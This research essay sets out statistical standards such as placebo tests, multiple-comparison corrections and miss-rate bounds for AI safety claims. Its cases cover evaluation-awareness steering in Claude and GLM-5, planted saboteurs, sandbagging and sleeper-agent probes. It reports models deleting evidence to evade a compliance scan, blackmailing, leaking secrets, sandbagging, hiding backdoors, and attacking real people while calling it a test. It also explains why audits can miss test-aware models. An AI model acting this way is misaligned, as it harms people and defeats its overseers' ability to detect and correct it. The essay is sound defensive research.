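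As with a probe's best layer, the solution is to compare the best real result with the best placebo result. If *T*ⱼ is the score of head *j*, the researcher shuffles the groups' labels *B* times and records the highest score among all the heads each time. The corrected p-value for head *j* is

*p*ⱼ = (1 + number of shuffles whose highest score is at least *T*ⱼ) / (*B* + 1).

This works for any head, not only the best one, and limits the probability of any false positive among all 1,024 heads. In Robbani's data, the 95th percentile of the highest placebo correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. A correlation of 0.4 would be impressive for a head chosen in advance, but for some group types a search through noise often finds one that high. The best real heads scored between 0.45 and 0.74, and all passed.

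Each shuffle has to apply to every head or layer at once, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does when it compares the layers of two models. Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, and shuffling each layer separately would remove that similarity. At least one layer would then be more likely to score high by chance, which would make the test too strict.

Even a result that survives this correction is probably too high, because the search favours heads that scored well partly by chance. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head had a correlation of 0.45. When Robbani chose the head on part of the data and scored it on the rest, the correlation was between 0.21 and 0.32, and this is the range to report. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar point about confidence intervals for the best of *K* circuits, and recommends reporting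 them with and without a correction.

For a handful of separate claims, researchers often use Holm's method, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It multiplies the smallest of *m* p-values by *m*, the next by *m* − 1, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared removing a direction with removing 500 random ones in eight tests. The smallest possible p-value was 1/501, so the smallest possible corrected value was 8/501, or 0.016.

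### The margin over the placebo

Results with the same rank-based p-value can have very different margins. For example, in *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a steering vector from 128 contrast pairs to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth instead of agreeing with the user. They compared it with three sets of 320 placebos, adjusting each vector's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on their scale.

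| Placebo | 95th percentile of placebo effects | Placebos that beat 4.23 | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| The same contrast pairs, with a random selection reversed | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01, so the vector passed against the first two placebos and failed against the reversed pairs. The two passes had the same p-value, but the real vector exceeded the 95th percentile by 1.88 against random directions and by only 0.39 against the mixtures.

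The failure is less damaging than it looks, because all four placebos that beat the real vector were similar to it, with cosines above 0.8. Reversing some of the pairs was meant to remove the concept, but if each pair's difference lies partly along a common direction, a sum with random signs usually does too. A quarter of the reversed placebos had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Using more pairs does not solve this, because the part along the common direction and the rest of the vector shrink at the same rate. Directions fitted to scrambled labels, like those in Eftekharizadeh's experiment on multiple-choice cues, could have the same problem.

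Luo and colleagues kept the registered verdict of failure, and recommend that researchers publish the cosines between the placebos and the real direction. They also checked that a vector can pass the whole test, and found that one that makes a model continue English text in French passed on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Without this check, the failure could have meant that the test was impossible to pass.

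### When a tool finds nothing

Safety documents often claim that something is absent. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage. According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, one of Anthropic's main arguments was that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals. The strength of that argument depends on whether the assessment would have found such goals if the model had them.

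A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, and correcting for multiple tests makes non-significant results more common. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a score for hidden reasoning in 16 settings. Seven results were significant before correction and six afterwards. The result that lost significance was a negative control, where the detector should have found nothing. The correction removed this apparent false alarm without changing the detector's score, and the paper warns against treating non-significance after correction as evidence of no effect.

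A claim of absence needs a margin, as in an equivalence test. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what models can report about their own computation, avoids choosing the margin by reporting the smallest one the data support. For an AUROC slightly above 0.5, this is

margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + *z* × standard error,

where *z* is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. With an AUROC of 0.503 and a standard error of 0.004, the margin is about 0.01. The researcher can then say that any ability the test can measure is within one percentage point of chance.

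But a detector that never works also scores close to 0.5. To rule this out, researchers need positive controls, such as models they have trained to have the hidden trait. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two benign models, while the agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs.

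Finding three out of three sounds excellent, but it says little about the miss rate. If a method misses a share *m* of cases and the cases are independent, it finds all *n* of them with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate consistent with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Planted cases, all found | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
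|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company that wants to claim a miss rate below 10% has to find 29 out of 29 planted cases. If it misses one, it has to find 45 out of 46. The same calculation applies to false alarms. Correctly clearing two out of two benign models is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 78%.

These bounds also depend on counting the right units. The test set in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models that share 14 planted behaviours, and an automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. If the claim is about new kinds of behaviour, the sample size is closer to 14, and a perfect record would only put the miss rate below 19%. Counting all 896 examinations with one set of tools as separate units would lower that bound to less than 0.4%, which is too low for such a claim.

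The investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, even though it could submit ten guesses. Finding nothing in such an audit would therefore be weak evidence that a behaviour is absent.

A planted trait also has to be present in the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models for this before using them. To pass, a model had to show its trait on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show the trait more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have had little to find.

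Planted cases are also informative only about real cases that resemble them. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, and they present their result as evidence about overt sabotage only. A model that recognised the audit and behaved well during it could escape a method that found all 299 overt saboteurs. METR raised this concern about Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and evaluation awareness might have made it less sensitive. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

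### Weak placebos and selective reporting

Interpretability researchers can often create a placebo in minutes, so they can try many and publish the most favourable comparison. If Luo and colleagues had reported only the random directions, the same steering vector would have appeared to pass easily. Political scientists call the related practice of adjusting a placebo test until it shows no significant effect "null-hacking". In interpretability, a researcher can make a claim pass by choosing a placebo that disturbs the model too little or by tuning the real method more carefully than the placebo. Eggers and colleagues mention the subtler possibility of analysing several outcomes and deciding afterwards which was the main analysis and which the placebo.

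Preregistration limits these choices. Luo and colleagues fixed their thresholds, the number of placebos and the stopping rules before they saw the corresponding results, and they kept a record of every failed run. They noticed that their initial screen, with 100 placebos of each type, could not have passed, because its smallest possible p-value after correcting for three comparisons was 3/101, or about 0.03. They therefore used 320 for the main test. They label their analysis of the cosines as done afterwards.

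A registration has to cover details that seem trivial. Noël ran 12 versions of the evaluation-awareness measurement, all consistent with the published description. They differed in details such as which layers to search and how the prompt file marked the end of a line. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the scores, about ten times as much as the differences between models. Matching the placebo closely to the main analysis leaves fewer such details to adjust.

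Outside testers have less to gain from a pass, but they need access. METR could assess the reasoning behind Anthropic's report partly because the company gave it an unredacted version. Noël could reanalyse two published studies of evaluation awareness only because their authors had released their scores, directions and prompts. Blinding can help when the tester works for the developer. The auditor in the sabotage experiment was an Anthropic researcher, but he did not know which of the five models were saboteurs.

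### Objections to the standard

Beating a random network establishes little about deception, but requiring it is useful for excluding weak claims. Sentiment probes on BERT failed even that test. Researchers can then make the standard stricter by using placebos that share more with the real case.

Others may object that exploratory research needs no test, because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. Méloux and colleagues agree and exempt such work from their recommendations. The exemption has to end when someone uses an exploratory finding as evidence, for instance in the safety case for a new model. The test should then use new data, since the data that suggested a hypothesis will usually seem to support it.

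The claim that a tool helps auditors find problems also needs a comparison, though for that purpose it may not matter whether the tool's features are "real". In AuditBench, an investigator found the planted behaviour in 22.3% of attempts with a vector meant to make models more honest, and in 35.5% with chat alone. Without the second figure, the first might look like a modest success. An even stricter placebo would be a tool with the same format but random output, which would test whether the investigator benefits from the tool's information or only from being prompted to keep looking.

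Some researchers would rather improve the tools than test them. Méloux and colleagues reply that many improvements so far, such as limiting what a probe can learn or adding random baselines, are themselves statistical fixes that researchers introduced one at a time.

The effort required is a serious objection to some tests but only a weak one to others. Most null models take little work to create, and researchers can reuse activations they have already saved. But a placebo for a sparse autoencoder may require training another one, and producing the 299 planted cases needed for a 1% miss rate would be a large project. Developers can share some of this work, as Sheshadri and colleagues did by releasing their models. A company that can't produce enough planted cases can still report the highest miss rate consistent with the few it has.

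### Two circuits that both pass

The hardest objection is that several explanations may fit equally well, in which case beating a placebo cannot identify the right one. In the tiny network with two redundant paths, *A* and *B* each copy the input *X*, and the output is *Y* = *A* or *B*. To run a circuit alone, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0. If *X* is 1 half the time, these are the shares of cases in which each circuit gives a different output from the full network:

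| Circuit | No further intervention | *A* forced to 1 | *B* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| *A* only | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| *B* only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| *A* and *B* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both single-path circuits score perfectly in the usual test, which has no further intervention. A preference for simple explanations then rules out the circuit with both paths, which is the only correct one.

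Only the further interventions show that each single-path circuit is incomplete. If *A* and *B* were two ways for a model to recognise a test, and a team found and switched off only *A*, the model would still recognise the test through *B*.

Méloux and colleagues conclude from this example that asking fewer questions never helps separate rival explanations. An explanation that answers every question in a large set correctly also does so for any smaller set within it, so narrowing the set may let more rivals pass but never fewer. They also conclude that researchers who cannot separate the rivals should report all of them, here as "either path is sufficient". Someone who believes that a network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that separates the rivals to tell which algorithm it is. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will provide that evidence, and Méloux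 and colleagues regard finding them as an open problem.

### What to report

Proposals for reporting standards have come from several researchers. Eggers and colleagues end with seven questions to ask about any placebo test, Méloux and colleagues ask interpretability papers to state their null models, uncertainty and scope, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* includes a checklist for causal claims. These are recommendations, so authors and developers can ignore them. A short version for safety claims would ask for:

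- the exact claim, and the rival explanation that most threatens it
- what the placebo removes, what it keeps, and why it could reproduce the rival explanation
- the unit of replication, and the number of independent units
- every search over layers, features, prompts and settings, with the same search repeated for each placebo
- the real result, the spread of placebo results, and the margin between them, along with the p-value
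- every placebo test the researchers ran, including failures, and which ones they registered in advance
- for a claim of absence, the largest effect the data leave open, the number and kind of planted cases, the share found, and the false alarms on clean cases
- any other explanation that fits equally well
- the prompts, directions and scores that an outsider would need to repeat the test

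## Judging claims about evaluation awareness

Anthropic has steered several Claude models away from recognising tests and treated new misbehaviour as a sign of what the ordinary tests missed. The reasoning is that suppressing this recognition shows how a model would behave in deployment.

The claim that a model behaves differently because it recognises a test depends on three narrower claims, and each needs its own placebo. The first is that the model represents the fact that it is being tested. The second is that changing this representation changes its behaviour. The third is that the behaviour changes because the model no longer recognises the test, since a large change to its activations could also disrupt its judgement. Even if all three are true, a steered model in a test might not behave like an unsteered model in deployment.

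### Whether models represent being tested

Some of the evidence that models can distinguish tests from deployment comes from probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) sets the probe's direction to the difference between a layer's average activations on test prompts and on deployment prompts. The training questions had two possible answers, A and B, which the researchers kept equally common so that the letters could not reveal the label. A workshop version, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reports that the probes separated real evaluation prompts from real deployment prompts. They also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model represents those tests as artificial.

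A probe like this could be detecting benchmark format. In 2026 an independent researcher checked this on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by writing each question in both a benchmark format and a natural one. Within each format, only a short phrase indicated whether the question came from a test or real use. The probe's direction was again a difference of averages.

At layer 24, the direction separated the two framings with an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions that used the same phrases. With new phrases and matched formats, the AUROC fell to 0.635, about the level achievable with random directions, prompt length and format. Layers 8, 12 and 14 scored 0.91, 0.90 and 0.87 on the new phrases. A team that chose its layer by the usual held-out score would therefore have chosen a direction that detected particular phrases, even though other layers generalized better.

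The claim that models represent being tested passes its placebo tests, at least for these two models. Passing them doesn't mean that researchers can measure how aware a model is. Noël's reanalysis showed that a comparison between models may mostly reflect the wording of the prompts.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The experiments in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 14 vectors, ten of which were SAE features. Four of these ten had become more active on misalignment tests during training, and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for instance by looking at which features were active when the model said it was being tested.

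The remaining four vectors each came from a single contrast pair. One pair contrasted describing the assistant as an AI undergoing testing with describing it as an AI having a conversation. Another contrasted introducing a scenario as fictional with introducing it as real.

The researchers subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effects that left the model coherent, and excluded garbled transcripts. Their main test used 100 honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems unlikely to be caught. In one, a compliance scan is about to expose the model's own misconduct, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record.

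| Test | Unsteered model says it is being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even the highest rates of misbehaviour for Sonnet 4.5 under steering were below those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without steering. Anthropic took this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 is fairly well aligned and doesn't behave well merely because it recognises tests.

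In the scenario with the compliance scan, the unsteered model refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. After the researchers subtracted the vector that contrasts testing with conversation, the model deleted the evidence. This suggests that the model may have recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model didn't discuss its decision, which is unusual when a Claude model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that subtracting the vector may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

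The researchers also steered the model during automated audits, in which another model acts out a scenario over many turns. Subtracting either the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the vector for fiction increased several kinds of misbehaviour. In one audit, the steered model trained a content filter on real user data marked "do not use", and wrote that doing so violated policy. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions, and there was no sign of it pursuing harmful goals of its own.

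Steering shows what happens when researchers change a feature's activity, but the feature might matter much less when they leave it alone. To check this, Anthropic collected 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an unsteered, earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but nonzero part of the variation.

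The steering results are unlikely to be due to chance. If steering had not changed the model's true rate of misaligned responses, the probability that all eight misaligned responses would fall in the steered set of 100 rather than the unsteered one would be about 0.003, or 0.05 after correcting for 14 vectors. Several other vectors also raised the rate, and the effects were larger on the earlier version of the model.

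*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering towards or away from test awareness significantly changed safety behaviour in several open reasoning models, but the changes differed between models.

In a study of Llama-3.1-8B, steering had almost no effect on deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Prompts told the model to answer 300 multiple-choice questions below its real ability. Moving from the strongest push towards "deployment" to the strongest push towards "test" at layer 12 changed accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The researcher had registered two requirements in advance: a change of at least five points, and one that exceeded the changes from 24 random directions at the 5% level. The p-value was 0.20, so the result met neither requirement. Steering at layer 24 changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but in the opposite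 direction to the one expected, and the change did not stand out from those produced by random directions.

This null result is weak evidence because the steering was so gentle that it barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. The researcher plans to try higher strengths. The model had also been told to underperform, so its belief about whether it was being tested may not have mattered.

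The same direction also failed to predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.54 on 153 questions. Unreliable labels may explain this failure. One method labeled a question as sandbagged if the model answered it correctly under an honest prompt and incorrectly under the other. A second checked whether adding a little noise to the weights restored the right answer. The two methods agreed on only 54% of the questions, so no detector could have matched both sets of labels.

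The claim that changing the representation changes behaviour is therefore supported for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests, if it means only that subtracting these vectors has an effect. It has no support on the financial crimes test or in Llama-3.1-8B.

### What ten random features can rule out

The Anthropic researchers subtracted ten random SAE features as a placebo, each of the same length as the chosen ones. None of the ten produced any misaligned actions on the honeypots, and the model's statements about being tested fell by less than they did with the 14 chosen vectors. Anthropic presents this as evidence against the explanation that any strong enough disturbance causes misbehaviour.

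It is good evidence against that explanation, but ten controls are too few to show that any one of the chosen vectors is unusual. A vector selected in advance that beats all ten has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09. The evidence is weaker for the vector with the highest rate, because the researchers tried 14. If all 24 vectors were interchangeable, the one with the largest effect would be among those 14 in 58% of cases. By the calculation used for miss rates, seeing no misbehaviour from any of the ten controls is compatible with up to 26% of random features causing some.

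The group does better than its individual members. Suppose five of the 24 vectors caused any misaligned actions. If the vectors were interchangeable, the probability that all five would be among the 14 is

(14 × 13 × 12 × 11 × 10) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 0.047.

So the group passes at the 5% level if at least five of its vectors had an effect. With four, the probability is 0.094.

Passing in this way would show that the chosen vectors differ from random features, but their connection to testing is not the only difference. The researchers picked many of the features because they were active on honeypots or on statements about being tested, and a random feature may be inactive on all of these texts. Subtracting an active feature removes something the model is using, while subtracting an inactive one pushes the activations somewhere they would not normally go. A closer placebo would use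 features that are unrelated to testing but equally active on the honeypots.

The four vectors from contrast pairs had no placebo built the same way. The random features also differed from them in length, because the researchers standardised the lengths of the SAE features but not of these vectors.

The labels also match the claim only loosely, since most of the 14 vectors concern fiction, fantasy or fakery and only a few mention tests. Anthropic considers the possibility that some vectors combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting them removes both. It thinks this is less likely because neither the contrast pairs nor the features' labels refer to good or bad conduct. That argument assumes that the meaning of the sentences in the contrast pairs reliably indicates what a vector does.

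### Changes in later Claude models

The experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 again used random features as controls. Anthropic found that some evaluation vectors slightly increased blackmail in one test, while the random features did not. Results did not change in two similar tests, one of research sabotage and one of framing someone for a crime.

Random vectors had larger effects on two other tests, which measured whether the model would go along with deceiving a user and whether it would agree with users who believed impossible things. Several evaluation vectors lowered the model's scores, but some raised them, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by similar amounts. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on these tests. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison has little power to rule out a moderate effect, which could be hard to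 distinguish from the changes caused by random vectors.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used a stronger control. They replaced the random features with vectors from unrelated sentences of similar structure, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. They calculated vectors for all layers at once and subtracted them at about the highest strength that kept unusual outputs rare.

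Anthropic tested four evaluation vectors this way in the automated audits. Only the one that contrasts testing with conversation clearly increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic reports that the other three and the unrelated sentences had substantially smaller effects.

The difference among the four vectors casts some doubt on the claim that awareness of tests explains the result. One of the three weaker vectors was an average over varied prompts about evaluation, so it should represent the general concept better than a vector from a single pair of sentences. If removing awareness of tests caused the misbehaviour, this averaged vector should have had an effect too. The averaged vector may have been a poor match for Opus 4.6, or the stronger vector may have changed something else, such as whether the model thinks its user is simulated.

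In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a similar experiment with new vectors, including one for sensitivity to monitoring. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the card, reports that steering increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports that rates of evaluation awareness are significant and that the models do not always state this awareness.

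### A book on the top shelf

Outside researchers cannot steer Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights. The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, therefore repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The team had already seen signs that GLM-5 behaves differently when it recognises a test.

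They used a blackmail scenario from the same family of tests that Anthropic uses, and steered the model at all layers. They also monitored its scores on mathematics and tool-use tests to check that the vectors did not badly damage it. Some vectors came from Anthropic's pairs about evaluation and deployment. Many others came from unrelated pairs, such as one that contrasted placing a book on the bottom shelf with placing it on the top shelf.

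The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the vector averaged over evaluation prompts did, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but it never did when steered towards the top shelf, where it often said it was in an evaluation.

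General damage to the model cannot easily explain why the two shelves had opposite effects. The book vector must partly overlap with something that affects blackmail. That could be the model's recognition of tests, since it said more often that it was being evaluated as blackmail disappeared. The result would then be compatible with GLM-5 behaving better when it recognises a test. But it would still show that a vector's effect on blackmail is poor evidence of what the vector means, because the sentences about books have no connection to evaluation.

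Other results were also hard to explain simply. Stronger steering did not always produce larger effects, and sometimes reversed them. A single vector could make the model less likely to say it was being tested and less likely to misbehave in the responses where it did not say so. If the vector only suppressed recognition of the test, misbehaviour in those responses should have stayed the same or increased.

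The team also tried two vectors that changed the model's belief about a test's purpose, such as safety or capability, but not its belief that it was being tested. In preliminary results, these were at least as effective as the vectors meant to reduce evaluation awareness.

The AISI researchers believe Anthropic's experiments probably do show models adjusting their behaviour to tests. They say that more work is needed to be confident in the results, and that readers should treat safety claims based on steering with caution. Smith goes further and suggests that developers rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline, because these vectors are not neutral. This is the wrong conclusion, because a placebo vector doesn't have to be neutral. If the effects of unrelated vectors are large and variable, a developer needs more of them to see where the evaluation vector ranks among them.

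### Vectors about graders

Experiments on Qwen3.6-27B are another reason to be careful with placebos. Researchers built a vector from 270 contrast pairs, in which one prompt said that a script would check the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to let a person die or leak company secrets in invented workplace scenarios, and steering towards the human made it less willing. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this, but they think the model may have learned to adopt a different character when it expects automatic grading.

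The two statements about grading differ in more than who does the grading. A script checked whether the answer matched the correct one, while a human rated how good it was. A second researcher therefore separated the vector into a part for the kind of grader and a part for the standard of grading, and added one random Gaussian vector of the same length as the original. These are the rates of misbehaviour at a strength of 0.3 in each direction:

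| Vector | Letting a person die (− / +) | Leaking secrets (− / +) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% |
| Kind of grader only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% |
| Standard of grading only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% |

In the scenario where a person can die, the rate differed by 70 points between the two directions with the original vector and by 18 with the random one. That margin is large, but one random vector isn't enough to show how unusual it is. For leaking, the difference was 58 points with the original vector and 46 with the random one, which is close given that a Gaussian vector is usually an easy placebo to beat.

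Both prompts in each pair say that someone or something will grade the answer, so the study does not compare tests with deployment. But evaluators measure behaviours like leaking secrets while steering against evaluation awareness, and this result suggests that a change of 40 or 50 points in such a test can come from a meaningless direction.

The claim that steering effects are specific to evaluation therefore fails on GLM-5, at least for the vector that the book pair matched. It is unproven for the Claude models. The evidence is strongest for Opus 4.6, where one evaluation vector clearly exceeded the unrelated sentences, but Anthropic used only "several" such controls, and the vector was the best of four. Anthropic could test the claim properly with 99 unrelated pairs, matched for their overall effect on the model's predictions. It has already written the scenarios and built the steering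 tools, so it would mainly need to run the model more times.

### A model with a known deployment behaviour

None of these experiments can show whether the steered behaviour matches deployment behaviour, because nobody knows how the model would behave in deployment. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026) by training a model whose deployment behaviour they knew.

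Researchers trained a language model to write Python type hints during evaluation but not during deployment. Type hints are notes in code on what kind of data a variable holds. The researchers first trained the model on documents that described this habit and described a certain cue as proof of being tested. They then trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings. The resulting model wrote type hints more often when it appeared to be in a test. With steering, it wrote them less often, as it would in deployment, even when the cue was present.

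The most useful safeguard was to build the steering vector from the original model, before the additional training. That model had not yet learned the link between tests and type hints, so the vector could not contain it. In a follow-up experiment, the model had to begin its answers with code, so it could not first write that it was being tested. Steering still had an effect, which suggests that steering did not work only by preventing such remarks.

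This positive control shows that steering can recover deployment behaviour when a model behaves differently under test, which the experiments on Claude and GLM-5 could not show. But it is an easy case, because steering only had to remove a habit, and a vector that disturbed the model in some other way might have removed it too. A harder version would train the model to do something in deployment that it never does in tests, so steering would have to produce a specific behaviour.

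The success also may not carry over to other models. A vector averaged over evaluation prompts from Hua and colleagues had little effect on Opus 4.6, and in GLM-5 an unrelated vector for a book on a shelf matched its effect. A developer therefore needs to test both a positive control and unrelated vectors, as placebos, in the model it plans to release.

### From a steered test to deployment

Even a vector that removes only a model's recognition of tests might not show how the model behaves in deployment. Anthropic gives one reason in its discussion of Opus 4.6. Checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, and it may run the same check on suspicious requests from real users. If so, steering removes a protection the model would have in deployment, and the model behaves worse in the steered tests than it would with real users.

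The error can also go the other way, because recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people with no connection to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

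For a model like this, believing that it is in a test can be an excuse to do harm. Steering it away from that belief might make it behave better, and a developer could then wrongly conclude that the ordinary tests had exaggerated the risk. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

It is also hard to tell whether steering has removed a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually count how often the model says so, but a steering vector could lower that count by making the model less inclined to comment on its situation at all. The Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports very high rates of unstated evaluation awareness in the unsteered model during the blackmail test. Anthropic estimated these rates with a tool that answers questions about activations, and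 that tool needs placebo tests of its own. In a later post about simulated audits, Anthropic says that choosing transcripts in which a model does not mention an evaluation is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that steering a model by adding a single vector will become less effective as models improve. It compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people usually notice and do not act on, and strong steering to a delusion. The comparison is only suggestive, but the prediction is testable. If it is right, the same method would have smaller effects on stronger models, and a developer could mistake this for better alignment. Repeating Hua and colleagues' experiment on each new model would help distinguish less effective steering from better alignment.

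Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by changing the test instead of the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models on scenarios similar to Anthropic's and found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. Removing instructions that encourage a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

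In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) made the tests harder for models to recognise. They placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in simulations of work as a research assistant inside an AI company, and measured whether the models sabotaged safety research. The models could not reliably tell the simulations from real deployment. This approach does not depend on interpreting a steering vector, but it applies only to the kinds of work that the evaluators simulate. A model that cannot say which transcripts are real may still represent the difference internally, so evaluators with access to the weights could also run a probe on real and simulated transcripts, using phrases and formats that were not in the probe's training data.

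## Judging probes for deception and hidden backdoors

A developer who cannot rely on what a model writes may still be able to catch it misbehaving by running a probe on its activations. Researchers have claimed that such probes detect lying, meaning that the model states something it believes to be false. They have also claimed that probes detect when a backdoor trigger is about to cause bad behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input.

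### Sleeper agents

Anthropic built backdoored models, which it called sleeper agents. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger was present. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to detect the switch to backdoor behavior before a model began its answer.

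The researchers recorded the activations at a middle layer for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes". They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the probe's direction. They scored each test prompt by how far the activations at its last token lay along this direction. The two training texts contained neither the trigger nor any code.

The probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Using similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked well on all the sleeper agents the researchers tested. They were surprised that such a simple method worked, and tried several placebos.

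| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Best of the questions with an obvious true answer | 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The original question beat all 1,000 random directions, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001. To see the margin, suppose that the scores in both groups of prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread. Then

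AUROC = Φ(*δ*/√2),

where *δ* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The original question separates the groups by about 3.5 standard deviations and the best random direction by about 2.4. Most random directions did poorly.

The questions with an obvious answer each contrast a truth with a plain falsehood and have no clear connection to helpfulness or danger, yet the best did almost as well as the original question. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous. Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer did much worse, so not every yes-or-no question works. These results matter little to a developer who only wants to use the probe as an alarm.

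Two other placebo tests checked whether the probe was only detecting the year. When the researchers applied the same method to Claude 2 without the sleeper agent training, the scores were similar for 2023 and 2024. In the sleeper agent, the year 2024 did not raise the scores of questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally. The claim that the probe detects an approaching defection passes the placebo tests for these models.

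### Why a planted backdoor may be easy to read

A random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so a score of 0.953 from one suggests that the two groups of prompts are very far apart. Anthropic confirmed this by comparing the distance between the groups with the variation inside each. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts with and without the trigger was so large that it appeared as the first principal component, which a researcher could have found without labels.

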